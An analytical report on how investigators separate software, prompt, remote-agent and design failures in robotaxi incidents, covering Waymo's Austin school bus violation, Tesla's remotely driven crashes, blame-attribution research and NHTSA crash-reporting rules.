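Even with the complete log of a request for help, an investigator must work out which part of the exchange failed. The software may have misjudged the scene, the prompt may have confused the person reading it, that person may have been careless, or the car may have acted on the answer despite evidence that it might be wrong. The school bus violation in Austin on January 12, 2026 is the best-documented case of this kind, because federal investigators published both the prompt and the reply. Tesla's remotely driven crashes pose a related problem, because in most of them the software could not continue and a person then drove the car into something.

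### Four explanations for the Austin violation

At about 7:55 that morning, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The empty Waymo car was in the left eastbound lane and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop.

Three vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent its prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by on the car's right before the agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it. Five of the six vehicles that passed were ordinary passenger vehicles.

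The passing drivers may have influenced the software. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, a Reuters story (Shepardson, 2026), reported that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its query. The NTSB gave the order of events but did not say why the car sent the query. If Shepardson's reading is right, the software may have detected the lights well enough but treated them as uncertain because nobody else was stopping.

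A perception failure would explain the car's request for help much better than it would explain the violation. Red strobe lights and two extended stop arms should be easy to recognise in clear daylight, and the software still could not identify them with confidence. But it detected enough to stop the car, and a car that stays stopped while its software is uncertain breaks no law.

The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" would be correct for a delivery van and also for a school bus with its lights off, so the software could not distinguish between the two cases. The quoted wording also did not warn the agent that a "No" would send the car past the bus, and people may take less care if they think they are only labelling a picture.

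The question's ambiguity can't explain the agent's "No" by itself. The bus had its lights flashing and its arms out, so the right answer was "Yes" however the agent read the question. Something else would also have had to go wrong, such as the agent looking at the wrong vehicle.

The agent's answer was wrong, but nobody has published the reason. A strobe light is dark for part of each cycle, so a stuttering video feed might have shown the lamps unlit. But a stop arm doesn't flicker, and Waymo's agents can rewind the video. The agent may have hurried, or may have been misled by the passing traffic, as the software perhaps was. To find out, investigators would need to know what was on the agent's screen and for how long.

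The remaining failure is that the car did not reject the answer. The stop arms were still out, in plain view of its sensors, as it drove past. Waymo tests its software's ability to refuse unsafe paths, but passing a stopped bus on an empty road can be illegal even when the car is not on course to hit anyone. In an earlier filing about similar violations, Waymo wrote that its collision-avoidance sensors "remained fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". A check designed only to prevent collisions could therefore have approved the manoeuvre.

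A more cautious design would keep the car waiting whenever an agent answered "yes", but let it proceed after a "no" only if its own sensors agreed. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, but that seems minor compared with the risk to a child crossing the road.

Based on the published facts, the violation required both a wrong answer and software that acted on it. The perception problem, the prompt and a decision by Waymo's management are all plausible contributors. According to Shepardson, the Austin school district had asked Waymo the year before to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused.

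NTSB reports usually list several contributing causes rather than a single one, and address separate recommendations to the manufacturer, the fleet operator and the regulator, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman expected the final report on the Waymo incidents to take 12 to 24 months. The account published in March 2026 is preliminary, and the investigation was still open in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises Reuters' coverage.

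### An earlier defect that looked the same from the street

Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were driving past school buses, but the cause it gave then did not involve a person. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, the company traced the problem to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that release, when a car had slowed or stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and drive it on to get out of the way.

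The feature is sensible, because a car should make room for a bus that needs to move, but the software was applying it to buses that were stopped while children got on or off.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. By the time of the filing, Waymo knew of 12 related citations, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

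On that same September day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, is based on a media report of the incident. The car in Waymo's first event only slowed to 5 mph, so the two descriptions may concern different buses.

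Driverless cars in Atlanta and Austin each stopped for a school bus and then drove past it, and the two incidents would have looked much the same to a bystander. Waymo attributes the earlier violations to a mistaken prediction by its software, but in Austin the car was waiting for an answer from a human agent. Engineers who confused the two causes might rewrite the prediction software when the prompt to the agent needed changing, or retrain agents who had played no part.

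Neither of the 2025 documents mentions a remote agent. This is weak evidence that no agent took part, because neither document describes how Waymo's remote assistance worked in these events. NHTSA noted that the Atlanta car had no safety operator inside, but someone could still have been advising it remotely. Waymo has given a general public explanation for the 12 citations, but there is no public record of the requests and replies in each event.

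The Austin violation on January 12 came eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The car initially stayed stopped, as intended, and moved only after the agent replied. The fix may have worked as designed but left another weakness, the car's reliance on a human's answer. But the car might soon have driven on regardless of the reply. Koopman, writing before the NTSB published the exchange, counted two failed fixes. If the agent's answer caused the car to move, the Austin violation is poor evidence that the recalled behaviour persisted after the fix.

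Other violations may be better evidence. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but it has not said how many involved a remote agent. Bot Mutiny points out that the total number of incidents is also confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many occurred after the fix.

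The public counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Shepardson gives at least 19 violations reported by Texas officials before the December recall. The school district said five of these happened in November, after a software update. Waymo was still installing the update until November 17, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported a district count of 20 by early January. Waymo's 12 citations cover only events, in any city, that it had linked to one particular behaviour.

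Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes that the reports come mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. The reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

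In Austin, a person supplied a fact and the software drove. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter that analyses Tesla's filings, reports that a remote operator was driving in five crashes the company has reported to NHTSA since July 2025. Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by then. The accounts of three of the five are detailed enough to separate why the operator took over from what caused the impact.

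The public learned of the first two crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding the written descriptions in its crash reports. Both happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the third.

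| Crash | Why the car needed help | What the remote operator did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | It had stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward | Accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb | Hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | Took over while the car was stopped and drove straight ahead | Hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph |
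| Houston, May 2026 | It had stopped on a dead-end residential road | Tried to recover the car from a grassy slope | Hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

The safety monitor had minor injuries from the fence crash that did not require a hospital stay, according to celebsover50's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, a repost of a WIRED article. The barricade scraped a wing and a tyre. Nobody was hurt in Houston.

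All three cars were stationary before the operator became involved. A stationary robotaxi can block traffic, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, but it won't hit a fence on its own. A person was driving because the software had failed, but something about how that person drove caused the impact. These two problems need different remedies. Better route-finding would have made the January takeover unnecessary, but it wouldn't help an operator see a barricade in a future takeover.

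"Something about that person's driving" could refer to more than carelessness, since a poor camera view, a slow connection or an unfamiliar control could each have caused the same crash. At 9 mph, a car travels about six metres in the 1.5 seconds an operator takes to notice an obstacle and brake. The 300-millisecond delay that the senator's office warned about would add only 1.2 metres, so delay alone is unlikely to have caused the car to drive straight into a barricade, unless the operator noticed the barricade very late.

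Delay is a more plausible contributor to the fence crash. The operator was accelerating and turning at once, and a person who sees the effect of their steering late tends to correct it too late. In Houston, a car moving at 2 mph would travel only about 27 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla called the stump "hidden", which suggests that the camera view may have contributed, though a person standing beside the car might not have seen the stump either.

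The cars may have had two other defences. The safety monitors in Austin were there to intervene, but it is unclear from the accounts whether either tried to brake or had time to. The cars' software might also have detected a fence or a barricade and stopped them. The cause of both crashes would depend heavily on whether Tesla's automatic braking stays active while a remote operator drives, and whether the operator can override it.

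Tesla's description of the Houston crash leaves it unclear who was steering. According to Platform Aeronaut's online copy of the *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car entered the slope while the ADS was "being supported remotely". That could mean the software drove onto the grass while following an operator's advice. In the next sentence, the "remote assistance operator" continues to recover the vehicle and makes contact with the stump, which suggests remote driving. Tesla also recorded a remote operator as the driver. The software may therefore have driven the car onto the slope, and the operator may have driven it into the stump.

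Two more crashes have since happened with a remote operator driving. Motorhead found that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. In the other case, Tesla gave no reason for the takeover.

Some writers have drawn a mistaken conclusion from the pattern in these crash reports, which omit remote interventions that end safely. Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, repeated the point in November. This would be true even if Tesla's operators were excellent. Electrek acknowledged that nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how often the operators intervene.

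For comparison, the newsletter Motorhead checked more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 and found no remote driving. Neither company lets its remote staff drive, so the result confirms a difference in design. It doesn't show that their staff never contributed to a crash, because a car that follows bad advice from them is still under the software's control.

### Replaying an event with one part changed

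To find the cause, investigators reconstruct the event, change one part of it and check whether the outcome changes. When a remote operator was helping the machine, investigators need to establish what the machine would have done alone, what information the interface and network delivered to the operator, and what a competent operator would have done with it.

In the Austin case, engineers could load the car's recorded sensor data into a simulator and run the same software twice, once with no reply from the agent and once with a "yes". Comparing the results with what happened would show how much the agent's actual "no" mattered.

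| With no reply | With "yes" | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits | Car waits | The wrong answer released the car |
| Car goes | Car waits | The software would have broken the law alone, and a correct answer would have prevented it |
| Car goes | Car goes | The answer made no difference, although it was wrong |
| Car waits | Car goes | Any reply released the car, whatever it contained |

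The top row seems most likely, since Waymo's cars waited for confirmation at dark traffic lights in San Francisco. But investigators cannot assume the top row is correct, because the recalled software sometimes drove past buses without needing a reply. If the second row is correct, the software was about to commit a violation and the agent failed to prevent it, so the software would deserve much more of the attention.

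Engineers can also keep the human error and change the machine's response. If software that required its own sensors to agree would have stayed put after the wrong "No", the lack of that check was also a cause. Two failures can each be necessary for the same event, so finding one does not rule out another.

To judge the operator, investigators need the images the operator saw, which may be much worse than those stored on the car. They could show a recording of the Austin agent's screen to 50 other trained agents, mixed in with routine requests so that none of them knew which one was being tested. If 20 also answered "no", the display or the prompt would be the likely cause. If all 50 answered "yes", a personal slip would be more likely. Even then, the true error rate for that scene could be as high as about 6%, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three for a sample of 50 with no errors.

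Even competent agents make mistakes. Suppose agents wrongly answer one school bus prompt in 200, and a fleet sends 1,000 such prompts a year. The company should expect five wrong answers a year, and five violations if its software acts on all of them. Dismissing an agent after each violation would not reduce that number.

The comparison also has to be fair to remote operators. Tesla's barricade crash looks inexcusable if the operator had a clear, wide view of the road ahead, but less so if the video froze while the car was moving. Investigators could put other operators in a simulator with the recorded video and delay, and count how many hit the barricade.

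Each step needs its own records.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What would the machine have done without help? | Sensor data; software version; the machine's plan and its confidence when it requested help; how it used the reply |
| What did the interface and network deliver? | A recording of the operator's screen; the prompt and the answers on offer; the time of every video frame and command |
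| What would a competent operator have done? | The same recording; the operator's training and instructions; workload and hours on shift; other operators' responses to the same scene |

In the Austin case, the public has only the prompt, the answer and the agent's location, which are a small part of the evidence. Investigators can get more from Waymo if the company kept it. The published evidence for each Tesla crash is a few sentences written by the company.

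A shared-control system can fail even when the human's and the machine's decisions were each sound on their own. Suppose a robot is heading for a post. Its software steers left and the operator steers right, and either turn alone would be safe. If the control system averages the two commands, the robot goes straight into the post. Citing earlier work by Trautman, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe this weakness in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. It affects systems that blend the two inputs without evaluating the resulting action. Changing either command would have prevented the crash, but the fault lies in how the system combined them.

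In their own method, the software takes the operator's command into account before choosing its action. This is relevant to robots that continuously mix human and machine control, and perhaps to Houston, if the software and the operator were both influencing the car on the slope. It is less relevant to Waymo, whose agents do not steer.

The method can also rule out remote help. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, Shepardson reports. Such braking takes roughly three-quarters of a second, and Waymo's agents need several seconds to answer a request, so no agent could have helped once the girl appeared. An investigator would only need to check whether an agent had advised the car shortly beforehand, for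 example about how to pass the SUV.

### The moral crumple zone

People often assign blame before an investigation is complete, and the blame doesn't necessarily match the causes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one way this can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

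One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators who trusted the light made the accident worse and received much of the blame. They had formal authority over the machine but depended on it for information.

A remote operator is in a similar position. The agent in the Austin case saw the street only through Waymo's cameras and display, and answered a question that Waymo's software had framed. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to examine the display before they judge the operator. The operator may still be to blame, since people can be careless with good equipment.

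In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame under shared control. They asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first. The researchers varied which driver was a human, which was a machine, and which made an error.

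When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. For example, the main driver might be on a safe course when the second driver steered the car into a pedestrian. When both drivers made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failing to intervene, participants assigned the machine a smaller share of the blame.

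If the agent made the only error in Austin, these results suggest that people would blame the agent, which would be reasonable. If the software should also have rejected the agent's answer, both made mistakes, and people would be likely to excuse the software too readily.

A later study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), comes closer to Elish's idea. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer.

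In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Mads Arnestad and colleagues found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistakes when the machine has a manual mode, even if the human had no time to use it. A company that says its remote staff can always step in may therefore unintentionally make the public more likely to blame those staff when the machine fails.

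Some results point the other way. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du ran four experiments, with about a thousand participants in total, comparing equivalent crashes caused by a human or by automation in the same kind of car. People judged the crash caused by automation more harshly and assigned more blame to the automation and its creators, partly because the crash provoked stronger negative feelings.

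These findings conflict less than they appear to. Liu and Du compared crashes with one clear cause, while Awad and colleagues found that people blamed machines less when both the human and the machine had failed. People may judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and leniently when it fails alongside a person. If so, their judgement depends heavily on whether they know a person was involved, which hidden teleoperation conceals.

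The experiments are a limited guide to robotaxis because they used short written scenarios in which the humans were drivers inside the car. A remote agent who answers one question about a car they have never seen might seem less responsible than a driver, but might seem more responsible to people who believe the agent was steering.

### Where concealment sends the blame

When a company conceals a remote operator's role, outsiders tend to blame the software. In March 2026, while Tesla was still redacting its crash descriptions, Electrek (2026) complained that the public knew only that a Model Y had "hit a fixed object at 9 mph". This was probably the January barricade crash, since the speed matches. The unredacted description showed that a remote operator had been driving, but a reader of the redacted entry would naturally have blamed the automated system, which Tesla reported as engaged.

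This is good evidence that concealment removed the information needed to identify the cause. It is weaker evidence about how readers assigned blame, because nobody has measured how many held the software responsible or changed their minds in May.

Hiding the operator made Tesla's software look worse, but revealing the operator would also have revealed that its cars sometimes needed one to drive them. For a company selling autonomy, that was more awkward than a minor crash at 9 mph. According to Electrek, the full descriptions showed that other drivers had caused most of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, so redaction had also made its crash record look worse than it was.

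Blame can shift towards the operator when a company discloses that a person was involved but withholds the conditions in which that person worked. Tesla's account of the barricade crash, for example, gives the operator's action and a speed but omits the camera view, the delay and what the operator could have known about the construction site. The account is consistent with both bad driving and a frozen video feed, but readers would most naturally blame the operator's driving.

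The Austin case could be misread in the same way. Anyone who knows only that an agent answered "No" to a question about a school bus with its lights flashing will probably blame the agent. The NTSB published the answer without calling it the cause. There is no public evidence that Waymo has blamed the agent or disciplined anyone.

The agent worked in Michigan, and no source gives the agent's pay or that of the Tesla operators, so the published facts do not fit the common picture of a low-paid overseas worker who takes the blame for a rich company's machine. The worry about pay is still reasonable, because a worker with little money and no access to the company's logs would struggle to show that a prompt was misleading or an image unclear. The company decides which of those records to release.

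The clearest case of a person bearing the consequences involves a safety driver inside the vehicle. In 2018 an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Years later, in 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

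That outcome supports part of Elish's argument, because only one person received a criminal penalty although investigators had also found failures at the company. The case is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, since the driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road. It is also a poor guide to hidden teleoperation, since everyone knew she was there. The cases from Austin and Houston include no comparable prosecution of a remote operator. The evidence that concealment shifts blame onto individual remote staff is therefore still mostly experimental, whereas Tesla's redacted reports are a documented case of an operator's crash looking like a software failure.

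## How US crash reports record remote operators

Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in the barricade crash, although a remote operator was driving. That entry was probably correct under federal rules. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Under the order, a system counts as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash can be recorded with automation engaged even if a person had taken over and was steering at impact.

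### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to the manufacturers and operators named in it, and to crashes on public roads. Its reporting duties are stricter for cars with an ADS than for cars with Level 2 driver assistance.

| What happened in the crash | Car with an ADS | Car with Level 2 assistance |
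|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage probably exceeds $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Damage is smaller, but the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Report the following month | No report |

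Tesla's remotely driven crashes are in the record because of the stricter rules. Nobody went to hospital after the fence, barricade or tree stump crashes, so Tesla probably would not have had to report them if it had classed its robotaxis as Level 2.

The order requires a company to report a crash that meets either of the conditions in the last two rows, which are damage above $1,000 and a car that was alone or did the striking. A remote operator who scrapes a barricade therefore causes a reportable crash, however little the repair costs. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), a submission from the officials who run state licensing and registration, misreads the order as requiring a report only when both conditions are met. AAMVA is right that companies no longer have to report crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS car and does little damage.

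A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into late crash reports from Tesla (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

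The order covers only crashes, so it did not require a report on the school bus violation in Austin. It probably doesn't cover pavement robots either, because it defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle made primarily for use on public roads.

### What the 30-second rule is for

The 30-second window keeps a crash reportable even if the software hands over to a person or switches itself off moments before impact, as it may do when it cannot cope with a situation. If companies had to report only crashes in which the system was active at impact, a disengagement one second earlier would keep the crash out of the record, and a company could even design its software to do this. Hogan Lovells' legal summary *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) shows that the window was already in the original order of June 2021.

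NHTSA has recently defended the window on other grounds. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published that May, cites the time it takes to switch between manual and automated control, and "mode confusion", in which a driver is mistaken about whether the system is on. Both are good reasons to look at the seconds before a crash. A driver who gets control two seconds before the car hits a wall has had little chance to prevent the crash, and the software that put the car there deserves attention.

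The definition of "engaged" is broader than the everyday meaning. NHTSA revised it in 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*), and the current text includes failed attempts to switch a system on. Automation could therefore count as "engaged" even if someone drove by hand for the whole 30 seconds before the crash and tried once to turn the system on, but it did not switch on.

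The breadth of this window does no harm when NHTSA is deciding which crashes should be reported, but it is a problem when the report form uses the same window to describe what happened.

### Two fields on the form

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data that companies submitted until June 2025, defines the form's fields. The field "Automation System Engaged?" records the highest level of automation active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company can enter "ADAS" (driver assistance) or "ADS" (automated driving), or state that it doesn't know. The field has no option to show that an ADS was active earlier but a person was driving at the moment of impact.

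The "Driver / Operator Type" field does not fill this gap. It describes the person responsible for operating the car, for the fallback or for any part of the dynamic driving task, but it has only one value, "Remote (Commercial / Test)", for everyone who works outside the vehicle. That value covers anyone "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance", so an operator with a steering wheel, who can crash the car directly, gets the same code as an agent who can only answer questions.

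The word "capable" is also a problem because it covers a person who did nothing. A company with remote agents on duty could reasonably enter "Remote" for every crash in its fleet. It could also reasonably enter "None", which means that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving task, because SAE International does not count remote assistance as part of that task. Two companies with identical operations could therefore fill in the field differently.

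NHTSA shortened the form in June 2025 but does not seem to have fixed these two problems. In comments on the data the following April, IIHS (2026), a road safety institute funded by US car insurers, was still asking the agency to fix both.

### A takeover 12 seconds before impact

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a service road that ends at a locked gate. Forty-five seconds before impact, the ADS stops the car and requests help. When the reporting window opens 30 seconds before impact, the ADS is still holding the brakes. At 12 seconds, a remote operator takes control and starts to reverse. At five seconds, the operator turns the wheel, and the back of the car swings towards a post that the camera doesn't show well. The car hits the post at 3 mph and dents its bumper.

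The ADS was active for the first 18 of the 30 seconds before the crash, and a remote operator drove for the last 12. The company must report the crash because the ADS was active within that window and the car was the only vehicle involved. The company enters "ADS" in one field and "Remote" in the other. Both entries are correct, but they would also fit a crash in which the software was steering.

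| What happened before the car hit the post | "Automation System Engaged?" | "Driver / Operator Type" |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS reversed into it while an agent was on duty but not connected | ADS | Remote or None |
| An agent drew a path and the ADS followed it into the post | ADS | Remote or None |
| An operator took over 12 seconds earlier and steered into it | ADS | Remote |
| An operator took over 40 seconds earlier and steered into it | Perhaps no report | Perhaps no report |

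An engineer would look for a different fault in each of the first three cases, such as poor detection behind the car, an unsafe path that the software should have refused, or a bad camera view. A reader can tell these cases apart only from the company's free-text narrative, not from the coded fields.

In the last row, the ADS stopped driving before the 30-second window opened. Whether the company has to report the crash depends on whether the ADS still counts as engaged while a person drives remotely, and the order doesn't settle this. Tesla's software checks the connection and limits the operator's speed, so Tesla could argue that the ADS remains engaged throughout. If it argued the opposite, crashes more than 30 seconds into a remote drive would go unrecorded. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car covers about 134 metres in 30 seconds, far enough to get out of most dead ends.

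### How Tesla coded its crashes

According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In two of those reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, so readers could learn about the operator only from the narrative.

Electrek's separate review of the same federal data in July 2026 supports part of this. Of the 22 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported by then, Electrek found that only the Houston crash was coded "Remote (Commercial / Test)". For the others, Tesla had left the field blank or listed an operator inside the car. Those others include the fence and barricade crashes, which must be the two that Motorhead found unmarked. Motorhead is the only source for the coding of the two most recent crashes.

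The order requires a "verified engaged" entry if the operator took over less than 30 seconds before the impact, so these entries may be consistent with the narratives, although Motorhead presents them as contradictory. A takeover that late is likely in the barricade crash, because the operator started from a standstill and hit the barricade at about 9 mph, a speed at which a car covers 120 metres in 30 seconds. The published descriptions don't give the time of any takeover, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can confirm this.

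Tesla's use of the operator field is harder to defend. Both unmarked crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car, so listing only an in-vehicle operator would have been true but incomplete. The older form had a combined value, "In-Vehicle and Remote", for crashes involving both. A blank field would have given no information about the operator. If Motorhead is right about the later crashes, Tesla has coded the remote operator in every such case since Houston, which is an improvement.

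Even a correctly coded field may not show what a remote operator was doing. Electrek took the Houston entry to mean that Tesla had told the government a person elsewhere was driving. Tesla's narrative does suggest that, but the code alone would also fit an agent who gave advice or was merely available. The coded fields can also be wrong. For a June 2026 crash in an Austin car park, Tesla wrote in the narrative that its car had come to a stop, but entered the car's movement before the crash as "Backing".

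NHTSA publishes the data on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* website, where charts group crashes by the type of system that companies reported as engaged. A crash with a remote driver therefore appears among the ADS crashes. NHTSA warns there that reports may be incomplete and that readers should consider all the fields together, but readers couldn't do that with Tesla's reports while the most informative field was blacked out.

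### The withheld narratives

A company may claim that three items in a report are confidential business information: the automation version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, the company brackets the words and sends NHTSA a supporting request. The agency tells companies to keep such claims narrow, but it withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a broad claim takes effect the day the company files it.

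For most of a year, Tesla was the only company reporting automated driving system (ADS) crashes to withhold every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility filed detailed accounts. Tesla argued that publishing the narratives would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use them to judge its progress.

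This argument has some merit, since a long run of narratives does show which situations a company's software handles badly. But Tesla's competitors accepted the same exposure, and some of the withheld text, such as the fact that a pedicab had clipped a Tesla's mirror at a red light, had little engineering value to a rival. In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) agreed that some technical details deserve protection, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

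In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its reports without the confidentiality claims. They covered 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Austin and all with a safety monitor in the car. The breakdown below sorts the crashes by what hit what, based on Tesla's descriptions.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran or reversed into the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit a stationary object with the ADS driving | 6 |
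| The Tesla hit a stationary object with a remote operator driving | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |

Much of this favours Tesla. In six of the eight crashes in the top row, its car was stationary, usually at a red light or stop sign. The only injury that led to hospital treatment occurred when an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was giving way to traffic. One of the six crashes with the ADS driving began with a punctured tyre. Other road users caused just under half of the crashes. Electrek's conclusion that the automated system was not at fault in most of them holds if the crash involving the dog and the two remotely driven crashes are also counted.

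The disclosure also showed that two of the eight crashes into stationary objects involved a remote driver. The public record had not shown this because the engagement field indicated an ADS, the operator field listed no one remote, and the narrative was hidden.

A company that claims confidentiality must still give NHTSA the full text of its crash reports, so Tesla's remote driving was hidden from customers, researchers and competitors, but not from the regulator. The agency could have asked Tesla about the fence crash at any time.

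Redaction is still an issue in crash records for Tesla's privately owned cars. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance software and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Those crashes are separate from the issue of remote driving, since Level 2 software relies on the driver in the seat.

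### What the insurers' institute asked for

IIHS tried to use the federal data to compare Level 4 cars with human drivers. It had to discard 25% of the crash records it examined because the event was not on a public road, was not a crash, or involved a Level 4 car that a person was operating manually. The coded fields were therefore not enough to identify the relevant crashes. IIHS did not say how many records fell into each group, so the 25% figure doesn't show how common manual driving was.

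In its comments of April 28, 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to record the exact SAE level in use immediately before impact, so that researchers could identify crashes in which a person was driving. It also asked that the operator field distinguish remote operation, which it described as directly manipulating the vehicle's controls, from remote assistance, and that both terms be carefully defined. Finally, it asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives.

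In the locked gate example, these changes would show that a remote operator was driving when the car hit the post. They would work less well for Houston, where the operator may have first advised the software and then driven the car, because a field that holds only one value would record the driving but not the advice.

### Why NHTSA kept the order unchanged

NHTSA received 14 comments and announced in its May 2026 notice that it would keep the order in its current form. It reasoned mainly that the order serves as an early warning of possible defects, so reports need only enough information to show which crashes deserve a closer look. The agency can get further details, including the specific SAE level, when it follows up. It also argued that many of the proposed changes would add to companies' work or require a costly overhaul of the reporting system.

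This is a fair answer for the agency's own investigators, who can read the full narrative and should know to ask questions if it describes a teleoperator driving into a fence. It is less satisfactory for everyone else, who cannot send a company a follow-up request and may find the narrative redacted. On redaction, the agency replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential information, and that it would keep reviewing whether it could release more.

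The workload argument is weak for these two fields. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA's justification to the White House budget office, estimates that companies will file about 5,425 initial reports of ADS crashes a year. It estimates that complying with the whole order will take them 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. If the two new fields added a minute to each report, companies would spend about 90 more hours a year in total, an increase of less than half a percent. NHTSA would also have to change its form and database, and it gives no separate estimate of that cost.

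NHTSA also argued that changing the 30-second threshold would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. That is a good reason to keep the threshold, but IIHS had not asked to change it. Companies could keep reporting every crash in which an ADS was active during the previous 30 seconds and add one entry for the moment of impact, so new reports would still be comparable with old ones. In the notice, NHTSA does not specifically answer the request to separate remote driving from remote assistance.

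The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and has invited data and research on the 30-second threshold for that purpose. If the agency publishes a proposed rule, IIHS and others can ask for the same fields again.

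## What remote help does to safety statistics

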